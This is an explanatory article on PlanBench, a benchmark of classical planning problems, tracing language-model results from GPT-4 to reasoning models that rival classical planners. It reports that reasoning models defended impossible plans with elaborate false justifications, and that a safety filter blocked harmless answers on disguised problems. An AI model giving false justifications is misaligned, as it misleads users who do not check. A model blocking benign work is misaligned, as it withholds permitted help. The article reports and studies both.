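# PlanBench and the finding that language models fail at classical planning

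## Classical planning and how PlanBench tests it

PlanBench is a set of test problems that measures whether large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that learn to continue text, can plan. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University released the first version in 2022. The problems come from classical planning, a decades-old branch of AI research. A classical planning program receives a complete description of a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions with fixed, known effects, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Most of PlanBench's problems involve a few colored blocks on a table. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of these, and almost none when the researchers disguised the names. By 2026 the best models matched leading planning programs on far harder problems.

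Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) argued in *PlanBench* that most claims about the planning ability of language models rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or recalling something it has read. A sensible wedding plan, for example, may come from wedding guides in the training text. PlanBench uses blocks because there is no such guide for a random arrangement of them, and a program can determine exactly whether a plan works.

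### States, actions and plans

A state, in classical planning, is the set of facts that hold at a given moment: the red block is on the blue block, the hand is empty, and so on. Anything missing from the set is false. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal (some facts that must hold at the end) and the available actions. Each action *a* has a precondition, pre(*a*), which is the set of facts that must hold before anyone can perform it. It also has add effects, add(*a*), the facts it makes true, and delete effects, del(*a*), the facts it makes false. So an action is executable in state *s* only if *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and performing it produces the state

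$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action can be executed in the state that the earlier ones produce and the final state contains every goal fact. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. When all actions cost the same, this means that no shorter valid plan exists.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, described in a manual for that year's competition between planning programs. Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, has four actions in PDDL. The one for putting a block on the table is:

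```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect (and (ontable ?x) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x))))
```

`?x` stands for any block, and `not` marks a delete effect. The hand can put a block down only while holding it. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top, and the hand is free. The other three actions are defined in the same way. Pick-up lifts a block from the table, unstack lifts a block off another block, and stack places the held block on another block. The hand can hold only one block at a time. It can lift a block, or stack another on it, only if that block is clear, meaning that nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

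### A four-block example

In one problem from the PlanBench prompts, the red block starts on the blue block, the yellow block starts on the orange block, and the blue and orange blocks are on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the red block. The reference plan has four steps.

| Step | Action | Facts that permit it | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | Hand holds yellow; red on blue; orange on the table; red and orange clear |
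| 2 | Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow and orange on the table; red on blue; red, orange and yellow clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | Hand holds orange; red on blue; yellow on the table; red and yellow clear |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange on red, red on blue; yellow on the table; orange and yellow clear; hand empty |

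No plan can be shorter than four actions. The hand needs two actions to lift the yellow block and let go of it before it can pick up the orange block, and two more to move the orange block.

GPT-4's answer had six steps. It began the same way, by unstacking yellow and putting it down. It then unstacked red from blue, put red on the table, picked up orange and stacked it on red. The plan is valid because each action can be executed in turn and orange ends up on red. But red was already clear, so moving it was unnecessary. Blue ends up alone on the table, which the goal neither requires nor forbids. PlanBench counts this plan as a success in ordinary plan generation. In the version of the task that requires the plan that takes the least time, with each block action taking one minute, the same six steps count as a failure because the goal can be reached in four minutes.

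### From problem generator to verdict

PlanBench's whole procedure is automated so that scoring requires no human judgment. A problem generator first produces random initial states and goals in PDDL. A conventional planner, Fast Downward, then solves them to provide example plans and the optimal costs. Next, a translator turns the formal description into English, using a sentence template for each predicate (a type of fact, such as `on`) and each action. It fills in the templates and joins them together, so `(on red blue)` becomes a statement that the red block is on top of the blue block.

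The finished prompt gives the rules of the domain, then a solved example with a tag marking the end of its plan, and then the new problem. Prompting with one solved example is called one-shot prompting, and prompting with none is called zero-shot. PlanBench's published baselines are one-shot. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), a wider study that uses many of the same problems, also tried zero-shot prompts and prompts written entirely in PDDL.

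An extractor then translates the model's reply back into PDDL. The example shows one action per line, and the extractor matches each line against the templates, or else takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. The end tag lets the extractor discard any commentary the model adds after the plan. If the extractor can't find a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

PlanBench checks plans with a program called VAL. Howey, Long and Fox wrote in *VAL* (2004) that they first developed it to support the third International Planning Competition. Howey and Long explained in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (2003) that such a program was possible only because the competition had settled on a precise meaning for the language, and so on what counted as a valid plan. VAL starts from the initial state, checks each action's precondition before applying its effects, and compares the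 final state with the goal. If the plan fails, VAL reports which action had an unmet precondition or which goal fact is missing. It never compares the answer with the reference plan, which is why GPT-4's detour with the red block could pass. It gives no partial credit, so a ten-step plan with one impossible step scores the same as gibberish.

A lenient reader would accept many invalid plans. When the Arizona State group gave GPT-4 the same four-block problem in PDDL instead of English, the model's plan was to unstack red from blue, put red down, pick up orange, and stack orange on red. This plan has the right length and the right kinds of action in the right order, and it ends by stacking the block that the goal mentions. But it fails at the third step, because yellow is still on orange. The solved example in the prompt had a single two-block tower, where the block to put down was also the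 block to build on. GPT-4's answer has the same pattern, even though these are different blocks in the new problem.

Tasks like moving things around a kitchen often have no agreed list of actions and preconditions to check a plan against, and Valmeekam and colleagues noted that human judges then tend to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt. In their own experiment, they showed GPT-4's suggested plans to 48 people who were solving block problems. Only three accepted a wrong suggestion as correct, but the problems had at most five blocks. They also worried that in studies where a person keeps pointing out a model's mistakes until the plan works, the person may be doing the planning. They compared this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

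### Eight abilities, two domains

Writing plans is only part of the benchmark. Valmeekam and colleagues included eight tasks:

| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write a valid plan for a new problem |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write a valid plan at the lowest possible cost |
| Plan verification | Judge a given plan and, if it fails, identify an unmet precondition or goal |
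| Reasoning about plan execution | Work out the state that a given sequence of actions produces |
| Robustness to goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again with its goal reordered, shortened or extended |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem for which the opening part of an example plan is enough |
| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change partway through |
| Plan generalization | Carry a repeating pattern in the example plan over to a new problem |

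Only plan generation and cost-optimal planning are full planning tasks. PlanBench calls the other six simpler auxiliary tasks, and some are much simpler. In one, the goal is the same as in the example but with its facts in a different order, so a model can succeed by copying the example plan. Replanning is closer to full planning. In the Blocksworld version, a program executes part of a plan until the hand is holding a block, then drops that block onto another clear block, and the model has to plan the rest from there.

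PlanBench's other domain is Logistics, where packages must reach given locations. Each city has one truck, which can drive between any two locations in that city, and one location that serves as an airport. Airplanes fly between airports. The six actions are driving, flying, and loading and unloading each kind of vehicle. A package can be loaded into a vehicle only if both are at the same location. In the cost-optimal task, loading or unloading takes one minute, driving takes two minutes and flying takes five, so the plan with the fewest steps may not take the least total time.

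The main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and there are another 500 for plan generalization. Logistics has 285 problems (the wider study used 200). Across all tasks, domains and disguised versions, there are about 26,250 prompts. The individual problems are tiny by the standards of the field. Five blocks can stand in 501 arrangements, and including the states where the hand holds a block brings the total to 866, few enough for a search program to visit them all.

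### Disguising the names

A language model might solve a block problem without using the stated rules, since "stack" and "on the table" already suggest how blocks behave. To remove that help, the researchers made versions of each domain with different names. In Mystery Blocksworld, pickup becomes attack, unstack becomes feast, put-down becomes succumb and stack becomes overcome. The predicates also change, so a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and an object "craves" the block it is on. The four-step plan from the example becomes feast *d* from *c*, succumb *d*, attack *c*, overcome *c* from *a*. A randomized version uses meaningless strings instead of misleading words, so pickup becomes 1jpkithdyjmlikck.

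None of this affects a classical planner, which uses names only to tell whether two symbols are the same, for instance whether the fact one action adds is the fact another action needs. As long as each old name gets its own new name, renaming preserves these matches. Substituting the new names turns any valid plan for the original problem into a valid plan of the same cost for the disguised problem, and reversing the substitution turns any valid plan for the disguised problem into one for the original.

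In the English prompts, though, the two versions differ in more than their names. The ordinary Blocksworld prompt omits some facts, such as that a block is on the table after the hand puts it down, presumably because they are common sense. The Mystery prompt has to include every effect, such as that the succumb action makes "planet" true, and presents them in stiff lists of facts. The PDDL prompts from the wider study allow a cleaner comparison because only the names differ.

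Planning researchers were disguising problems by renaming their objects and operators before language models existed. Drew McDermott organized problems for the first planning competition in June 1998, and according to *AIPS Competitions*, a 2002 account of the early contests, his mystery domain had "semantically useless names for objects and operators". Two of the domains that year were disguised Logistics problems. Valmeekam and colleagues credit McDermott with the idea and say its purpose was to check that the competing planners were domain-independent, with no special knowledge of trucks and packages built in. PDDL also came out of the competition, and McDermott (2000), in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, described how the notation emerged from long discussions in the rules committee. ICAPS's *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998* records that 52 of the 140 problems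 in the main track's first round were not solved by any entrant. Yet many of the plans that the programs did find were 30 or 40 steps long, and some had more than 100 steps.

### Publication history

The project began in 2022 with informal tests of GPT-3. Kambhampati told The Next Web that the group had wondered what "emergent" abilities the model might have on the simplest planning problems, and had found it "pretty spectacularly bad". *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, a workshop paper published that year, reported results for two versions of GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM. In February 2023 Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues posted a longer version, the first to carry the title of the wider study. It tested seven abilities, not including plan verification, and only in Blocksworld. It also excluded answers from which the extractor could not recover a plan. Later papers mark such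 answers wrong, so the early percentages are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

The group then split the material between two papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. *PlanBench* presents the benchmark, with all eight tasks and baseline scores for GPT-4 and an older model. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* focuses on plan generation, tests more models and more kinds of prompt, and examines whether a model's flawed plans can still help a conventional planner or a person.

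## What GPT-4 and other models achieved up to 2024

Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State tested GPT-4 between March and May 2023, soon after its release, and gave it one attempt at each problem. With prompts in English, GPT-4 scored as follows.

| Domain | One-shot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 (34.3%) | 210 of 600 (35%) |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 (14%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
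| Mystery Blocksworld | 26 of 600 (4.3%) | 1 of 600 (0.2%) |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 12 of 600 (2%) | 0 of 600 |

In their abstract, Valmeekam and colleagues reported an average success rate of about 12% for GPT-4. That figure combines ordinary and disguised problems, and it matches the average of the eight percentages in the table. The four percentages for ordinary Blocksworld and Logistics average 23%, while the four for the disguised versions average less than 2%.

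GPT-4 was still far ahead of its predecessors. On one-shot Blocksworld, GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 problems and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved 37. The best of the older models solved 54. GPT-3.5 solved none of the disguised problems written in English, and it usually answered that the problem had no solution.

### Attempts to raise the scores

GPT-4 did worse when the prompts were in PDDL, solving 75 of the 600 Blocksworld problems one-shot and 106 zero-shot. The ordinary and Mystery versions of these prompts differ only in the names they use, yet on the Mystery version the zero-shot score fell from 106 to 3 and the one-shot score from 75 to 17. The stiff wording of the English Mystery prompts therefore can't be the main reason for the drop.

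Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, helped only a little. The solved example in the prompt listed the state before each action, why the action was possible and the state afterwards, and GPT-4 had to do the same for the new problem. It solved 214 of 600 Blocksworld problems this way, barely more than before, and 54 on Mystery Blocksworld, about twice as many as before but still only 9%. The steps it wrote could also be wrong. In the disguised version of the four-block example, it began by attacking object *d* (picking up the yellow block) because *d* was supposedly a "planet" (on the table), but the state it had just written out did not include that fact.

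Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, made more difference. Valmeekam and colleagues prepared 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems that were not in the test set, and used 800 to train GPT-3 and 200 for validation. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test problems, compared with 6 for the original. They called the impact limited. The improvement was large, about twentyfold, but 20% is a poor score after training on 800 problems from the same domain.

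In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) later added a glossary to the Mystery prompt that gave the ordinary meaning of every disguised term, so that GPT-4 could plan with blocks and then translate the plan back. GPT-4 scored 10% with the glossary, compared with about 35% on ordinary Blocksworld. Language models are good at translation, so a model that could combine it with planning should have had similar scores on both.

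### How people did

To see how hard the problems are for humans, the researchers recruited 50 people online and gave each of them one Blocksworld problem, picked at random from the same 600. The participants read the same rules as the models and saw a solved example. Of the 50, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, though nobody had asked for the shortest plan. The other 11 plans each contained an action that could not be executed.

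This human baseline is rough. Fifty people each attempted one problem, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The researchers also recommended pen and paper and paid a bonus for a valid plan. Most importantly, the participants saw only ordinary Blocksworld, so the study gives no human score to compare with GPT-4's 4% on the Mystery version, in which objects "crave" each other.

### Where the plans went wrong

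Because VAL gives no partial credit, the researchers checked GPT-4's plans again under looser rules to see how close they came to working. In one version they ignored the delete effects of actions, so that a fact, once true, stayed true. In another they ignored preconditions, so that any action could be performed at any time. In the most lenient version they ignored both. A plan with actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ then passes if

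$$G \subseteq I \cup add(a_1) \cup \dots \cup add(a_n),$$

where *I* is the set of facts that hold at the start and *G* is the set of goal facts. The order of the actions no longer matters. In the four-block example, any plan that stacks orange on red at some point would pass, even if yellow were still sitting on orange.

About 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans did not contain all the actions needed to produce the goal facts, in any order. Many of the failures were therefore more basic than a forgotten precondition. GPT-4 also did not do reliably better on problems with short solutions, which are normally easier for search programs.

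PlanBench's other tasks tested GPT-4 without requiring it to write a plan from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues published its one-shot scores for most of these tasks, along with scores for Instruct-GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The plan verification prompt was an exception, with three examples instead of one.

| Blocksworld task | GPT-4 | Instruct-GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | 206/600 | 41/600 |
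| Cost-optimal planning | 198/600 | 35/600 |
| Plan verification | 352/600 | 72/600 |
| Reasoning about plan execution | 191/600 | 4/600 |
| Replanning | 289/600 | 40/600 |
| Plan generalization | 141/500 | 49/500 |
| Plan reuse | 392/600 | 102/600 |
| Same goal, reordered | 461/600 | 467/600 |
| Same goal, shortened | 522/600 | 467/600 |
| Same goal, extended | 348/600 | 363/600 |

The older model solved only 41 new problems, but it did as well as GPT-4 when the goal was only reordered, so that copying the example plan was enough.

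The scores for verification and plan execution are harder to reconcile. The reliable way to check a plan is to work out the state after each action, which is also how one predicts the plan's result. Yet GPT-4 judged 352 plans correctly and predicted the result of only 191. This suggests that it often judged plans without tracking the states, but prediction is also the more demanding task. To predict a result, the model has to describe the whole final state, while to judge a plan it only has to answer "valid" or identify the fault and one missing fact.

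### Later models

Valmeekam and colleagues kept testing new models on the same 600 problems. These are some of the scores, out of 600, that they had collected by September 2024 for models without the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1 that month.

| Model | Blocksworld, one-shot | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
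| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B raised the best Blocksworld score to 62.6%. No model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld with these prompts, and none solved more than the 26 problems that GPT-4 had solved in 2023. Including a solved example in the prompt often lowered scores on ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 Turbo solved 241 problems without one and 138 with one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery Blocksworld score because a safety filter blocked its answers as potentially dangerous, presumably due to words like "attack" and "pain".

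One example may have been too few for the disguised problems. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models from October 2024 with PDDL prompts that contained 16 solved examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of Blocksworld problems and 22.3% of Mystery problems. The Mystery score was still less than half the Blocksworld score, but it was about five times the best in the Arizona State table.

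### Flawed plans as a starting point

A plan that fails may still be useful to a program that can repair it. LPG is a conventional planner that starts from a draft plan and removes its flaws until the plan is valid. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it GPT-4's one-shot plans as drafts and compared them with an empty draft and with random plans of the same length. The table shows the average number of search steps LPG needed.

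| Domain | Empty draft | Random draft | GPT-4's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

Starting from GPT-4's draft plans instead of an empty draft reduced the LPG planner's work by almost half in Blocksworld and by a third in Logistics. Part of the Blocksworld reduction presumably came from the third of GPT-4's plans that were already valid. In Mystery Blocksworld, starting from GPT-4's drafts was slightly worse than starting from an empty one. The finished plans were all valid, but they were longer than the ones LPG built from an empty draft, with 10.8 actions instead of 8.5 in Blocksworld and 32 instead of 24 in Logistics.

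Of the 48 people who saw GPT-4's suggestions, 33 solved their Blocksworld problem, compared with 39 of the 49 who worked unaided, a difference that was not statistically significant. The suggestions also did not significantly change the time people took or the mental effort they reported.

### Error reports from VAL

The researchers also had GPT-4 repair its own plans. In each domain, they took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed, sent it VAL's report of what was wrong with its plan, and asked for a new plan, repeating this for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of the 50 Blocksworld problems, 35 of the 50 Logistics problems and 5 of the 50 Mystery problems. The successful repairs took between three and four rounds on average in the ordinary domains and seven in the Mystery version.

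In one Logistics problem, two packages and an airplane were at the same airport, and the packages had to go to another. GPT-4 began by flying the empty plane away, which was the first step in the solved example. It kept that first step through five error reports. On the sixth attempt it loaded both packages before taking off, and the plan was valid.

GPT-4 failed to solve the disguised four-block problem. All six plans it proposed began by moving the red block, which was already where it needed to be. The sixth plan would have worked without two unnecessary steps that put the blue block on top of the red one. After VAL reported that the red block was not clear, GPT-4 declared the goal impossible and stuck to that answer until the rounds ran out. The prompt printed for this problem also has a mistake in its stacking rule, which lists "pain", the disguised term for a block being held, among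 both the facts that become true and the facts that become false. The mistake does not affect the correct four-step plan, but it could have misled the model on problems that require more stacking.

The 82% for Blocksworld is the share of problems GPT-4 repaired out of 50 it had already failed. If it had repaired the same share of all its failures, it would have solved about 88% of the full set.

### The LLM-Modulo proposal

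*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, ICML 2024) proposed a general version of this set-up. In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model proposes a plan and outside programs called critics evaluate it. Some critics check hard requirements, such as preconditions or a budget. Others judge style and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the problems they find into a new prompt, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts the plan.

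The system can still fail to find a plan, because the language model may never propose a good one, but it cannot return a plan that breaks the rules its critics enforce. This guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which human experts would write once for each domain with a language model's help. The proposal keeps people out of the repeated corrections to save their time and to avoid the Clever Hans problem.

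Kambhampati and colleagues conceded that programs like Fast Downward already solve classical planning problems with far less computation. They argued that their design is meant for problems that don't fit the notation such planners require, where it may be easier to write several separate checks than a complete solver. Their example was a travel-planning benchmark on which the best earlier methods had succeeded 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Automated critics raised the success rate about sixfold within ten rounds, but that still left nearly every trip unsolved.

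### Models as their own critics

LLM-Modulo would be unnecessary if language models could find the mistakes in their own plans. Many researchers expected that they could, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The Arizona State group doubted that this argument applied to language models, which in its view retrieve answers rather than compute them.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. The model solved 40 in a single attempt, 55 when it could check and revise its plans, and 88 when the plan validator VAL did the checking. GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans that the self-checking system returned.

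That last figure understates how well GPT-4 checked plans. The system stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so when it correctly rejected an invalid one, the system usually tried again and the rejection was not counted. The runs averaged about three and a half plans each, which means that GPT-4 had rejected roughly 250 earlier plans, but the published breakdown covers only the final ones. GPT-4's approval was still unreliable, since 38 of the 92 final plans it approved were wrong.

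On graph coloring problems, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and rejected correct answers. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, asked it to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a color. It solved 16 of 100 graphs in one attempt and only 1 when it checked its own work. In 40 of the self-checking runs, it produced a correct coloring at some point but rejected it, usually by citing connections that didn't exist.

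An outside checker raised the score to nearly 40, and the amount of detail it gave about the errors hardly mattered. Taking fifteen independent guesses and having a program pick out any correct one worked equally well. In Blocksworld, detailed feedback may have helped a little. GPT-4 produced valid plans for 43 of 50 problems when given VAL's reports, compared with 37 when told only that its plan was invalid. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to an arithmetic puzzle and Mystery Blocksworld. They found that repeating the original prompt until an outside checker accepted the answer kept most of the benefit. Much of the improvement in these experiments therefore came from making more attempts and checking them reliably.

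The Arizona State group's negative results on self-checking did not hold for later models with better instructions. Bohnet and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro go through its plan one action at a time, looking up and checking the preconditions and writing out the resulting state. The check was repeated five times and decided by majority vote. The model's Blocksworld score rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL as the checker. Much of the improvement came from the instructions. On problems with three to seven blocks, self-checking raised the score from 56% to 80% when the prompt included the rules and the step-by-step procedure, but by only about one point when the prompt left out both and simply asked the model to verify the plan with a chain of thought. The Arizona State prompts had included the rules but had not specified how to carry out the check.

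On Mystery Blocksworld, self-checking raised Gemini's score from 22.3% to 37.8%. VAL did no better as the checker, at 37.3%, so the model's difficulty there was generating valid plans rather than checking them.

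## Reasoning models, from o1 to the level of classical planners

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI kept its method secret, but DeepSeek described how it trained a similar model, R1, which it released in early 2025. As Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam explained in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), DeepSeek used questions whose answers a program can check. The model wrote several attempts at each question, and the training made attempts like those with correct final answers more likely, without checking the steps in between.

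Within about a week of the release, Valmeekam and colleagues had run o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on the 600 PlanBench problems. They later added R1. These are the zero-shot results.

| Domain | o1-preview | o1-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 587 (97.8%) | 340 (56.6%) | 582 (97%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 317 (52.8%) | 115 (19.1%) | 256 (42.6%) |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 224 (37.3%) | – | – |

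The best earlier model had solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and none had reached 5% on the Mystery version in the group's tests. By October the group had also tested o1-preview on Logistics, where it solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 had solved at most 14% of the ordinary Logistics problems.

The group wrote new random strings for the third test in case the familiar Mystery words were in o1's training data. But the group also switched the prompts from English to PDDL, so the drop from 52.8% to 37.3% may not be due to the names alone. Another change favored o1-preview. The model often ignored formatting instructions, so the group had GPT-4o-mini translate its answers into PDDL before checking them. This is more forgiving than matching lines against templates, but it could hardly explain a rise from 4% to 53%.

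Other researchers tested o1-preview on domains outside PlanBench, including bartending, changing tires and painting floor tiles, in a pilot study titled *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024). They found that it followed the rules better than GPT-4 but often added redundant actions and struggled with complicated spatial layouts.

### Longer problems and impossible ones

The 600 standard problems need between 2 and 16 steps, so Valmeekam and colleagues made 110 larger Blocksworld problems with the ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks, and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview's score fell to 23.6% (26 problems) on this larger set, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

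A restriction on the preview version may partly explain this. On longer problems, the number of hidden reasoning tokens (the word fragments that make up the chain of thought) stopped rising, as if the model had reached a cap. The researchers suspected that a version without the cap would do better.

DeepSeek R1 also did much worse outside the standard set. In *Inspire or Predict?* (2025), a study of how language models might assist the planner Fast Downward, R1 alone solved 35 of 50 block problems, 13 of 42 Logistics problems and 4 of 22 in Depot, a warehouse domain. It solved none of the 30 problems in "Mystery (Round-1)". Judging by the name, these were probably McDermott's own disguised problems from the 1998 competition, which are not about blocks.

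To test whether models can recognize when no plan exists, Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 of the standard problems and made each goal impossible by adding one fact to it. For example, if the goal is to have the orange block on the red one, adding that red must also be on orange leaves no solution. They gave o1-preview the full PDDL rules so that it could not count a block as being "on" everything below it.

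| Answer to an impossible problem | Blocksworld | Randomized Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Says that no plan exists | 27% | 16% |
| Returns an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Returns a full plan, necessarily wrong | 54% | 79% |

The researchers counted empty plans as wrong, because an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. Even if they had counted them as right, o1-preview would have solved fewer than half of the impossible Blocksworld problems. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable randomized problems impossible, though it never made this mistake on ordinary Blocksworld. Kambhampati and colleagues added that reasoning models often defended their impossible plans with elaborate, plainly false justifications, which could persuade a user who did not check.

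### What the answers cost

OpenAI charged the same rate for the hidden reasoning tokens as for visible output. As a result, 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 with GPT-4. The first week of tests on o1 models cost $1,897.55.

o1-preview was also slow, taking an average of 40 seconds for an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 83 seconds for a Mystery problem and 111 seconds for a randomized one. Fast Downward, running on a personal computer, took 0.265 seconds in all three cases and solved every problem. It was therefore between 150 and 420 times faster, or two to three orders of magnitude, though Valmeekam and colleagues called it "many orders of magnitude faster". They suggested that someone with a planning problem in English could use a cheap language model to translate it into PDDL and then solve it with a planner.

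One answer from o1-preview cost about as much as 23 from GPT-4. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, the journal version of the o1 study, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) reported a case where other ways of using extra computation matched o1 at the same price. A common method is to generate many answers and have a program pick out a correct one. This works only if the model produces a valid plan at least occasionally, and GPT-4 rarely did on the Mystery problems.

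R1 soon weakened the argument about price. It scored nearly the same as o1-preview on ordinary Blocksworld but cost $2.07 per 100 problems, about a twentieth of o1-preview's cost and barely more than GPT-4's.

Kambhampati and colleagues also paired o1 with an outside checker in an LLM-Modulo system and reported that this raised its accuracy further. They concluded that reasoning models are most useful as better generators of guesses.

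### New problems from eight competition domains

By 2025 the standard Blocksworld set was too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and its problems had been public for years. In November 2025 the planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published a comparison of language models with classical planners on much larger problems, and in 2026 they added newer models in a revised version. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) called the comparison a significant turning point.

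The problems come from eight domains in the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new problems in each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. For each domain, the table gives the size of the largest problem and the longest plan that LAMA, one of the classical planners, found.

| Domain | Task | Largest problem | LAMA's longest plan |
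|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 477 blocks | 1,194 steps |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 252 steps |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with several robots | 899 tiles | 62 steps |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 1,438 steps |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 29 rovers | 1,194 steps |
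| Sokoban | Push boxes onto target squares without pulling them | 78 boxes | 860 steps |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 21 steps |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 49 vehicles | 212 steps |

Bohnet and colleagues say that language models solved problems of up to 477 blocks and wrote plans of 1,194 steps, but the table does not establish this. The 477 blocks are the upper end of the problem sizes in the test, and the 1,194 steps are the length of a plan by LAMA.

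Each model received the domain and the problem in PDDL. The prompt also contained two solved examples from other domains (Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms), so a model could not copy the pattern of a solution as GPT-4 had done with blocks. It ended with a short checklist telling the model to use only the actions in the domain and to check that each could be executed. The models had no tools, so they could not write a search program or call a planner. They had one attempt at each problem, and VAL checked the result.

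The researchers then repeated the test with all the meaningful names disguised. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Coverage, the number of problems solved, was as follows.

| System | Ordinary names, of 360 | Disguised names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

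GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the comparison, solved no problems. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without reasoning training, solved 20, but none of them when the names changed. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary problems as LAMA, though the best planner solved 29 more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than any planner.

Disguising the names also had less effect on each successive model. R1 lost 41% of its coverage, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. With disguised names, Gemini solved three fewer problems than the best planner, which is too small a difference to rank them by.

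Gemini's lead of 11 problems on the ordinary versions is also small, and it depends on the choice of domains. Planners were clearly ahead in Rovers, by 34 problems to 16, and in Miconic, where they solved all 45 and Gemini solved 36. Miconic's elevator problems are conceptually simple, since the elevator can fetch the passengers one after another. But plans in both domains can require more than a thousand steps, and one wrong step ruins a plan. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 1,000-step plan only about 37% of the time. Length can't fully explain the Rovers result, though, because Gemini did much worse there than in Miconic.

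### What the limits mean for the comparison

A planner's coverage depends on its time and memory limits. An ordinary computer can provide the 30 minutes and 8 GiB allowed here, and a planner with more of both would presumably solve some more problems. The gain might be modest, because the number of states to search can grow exponentially with the size of a problem.

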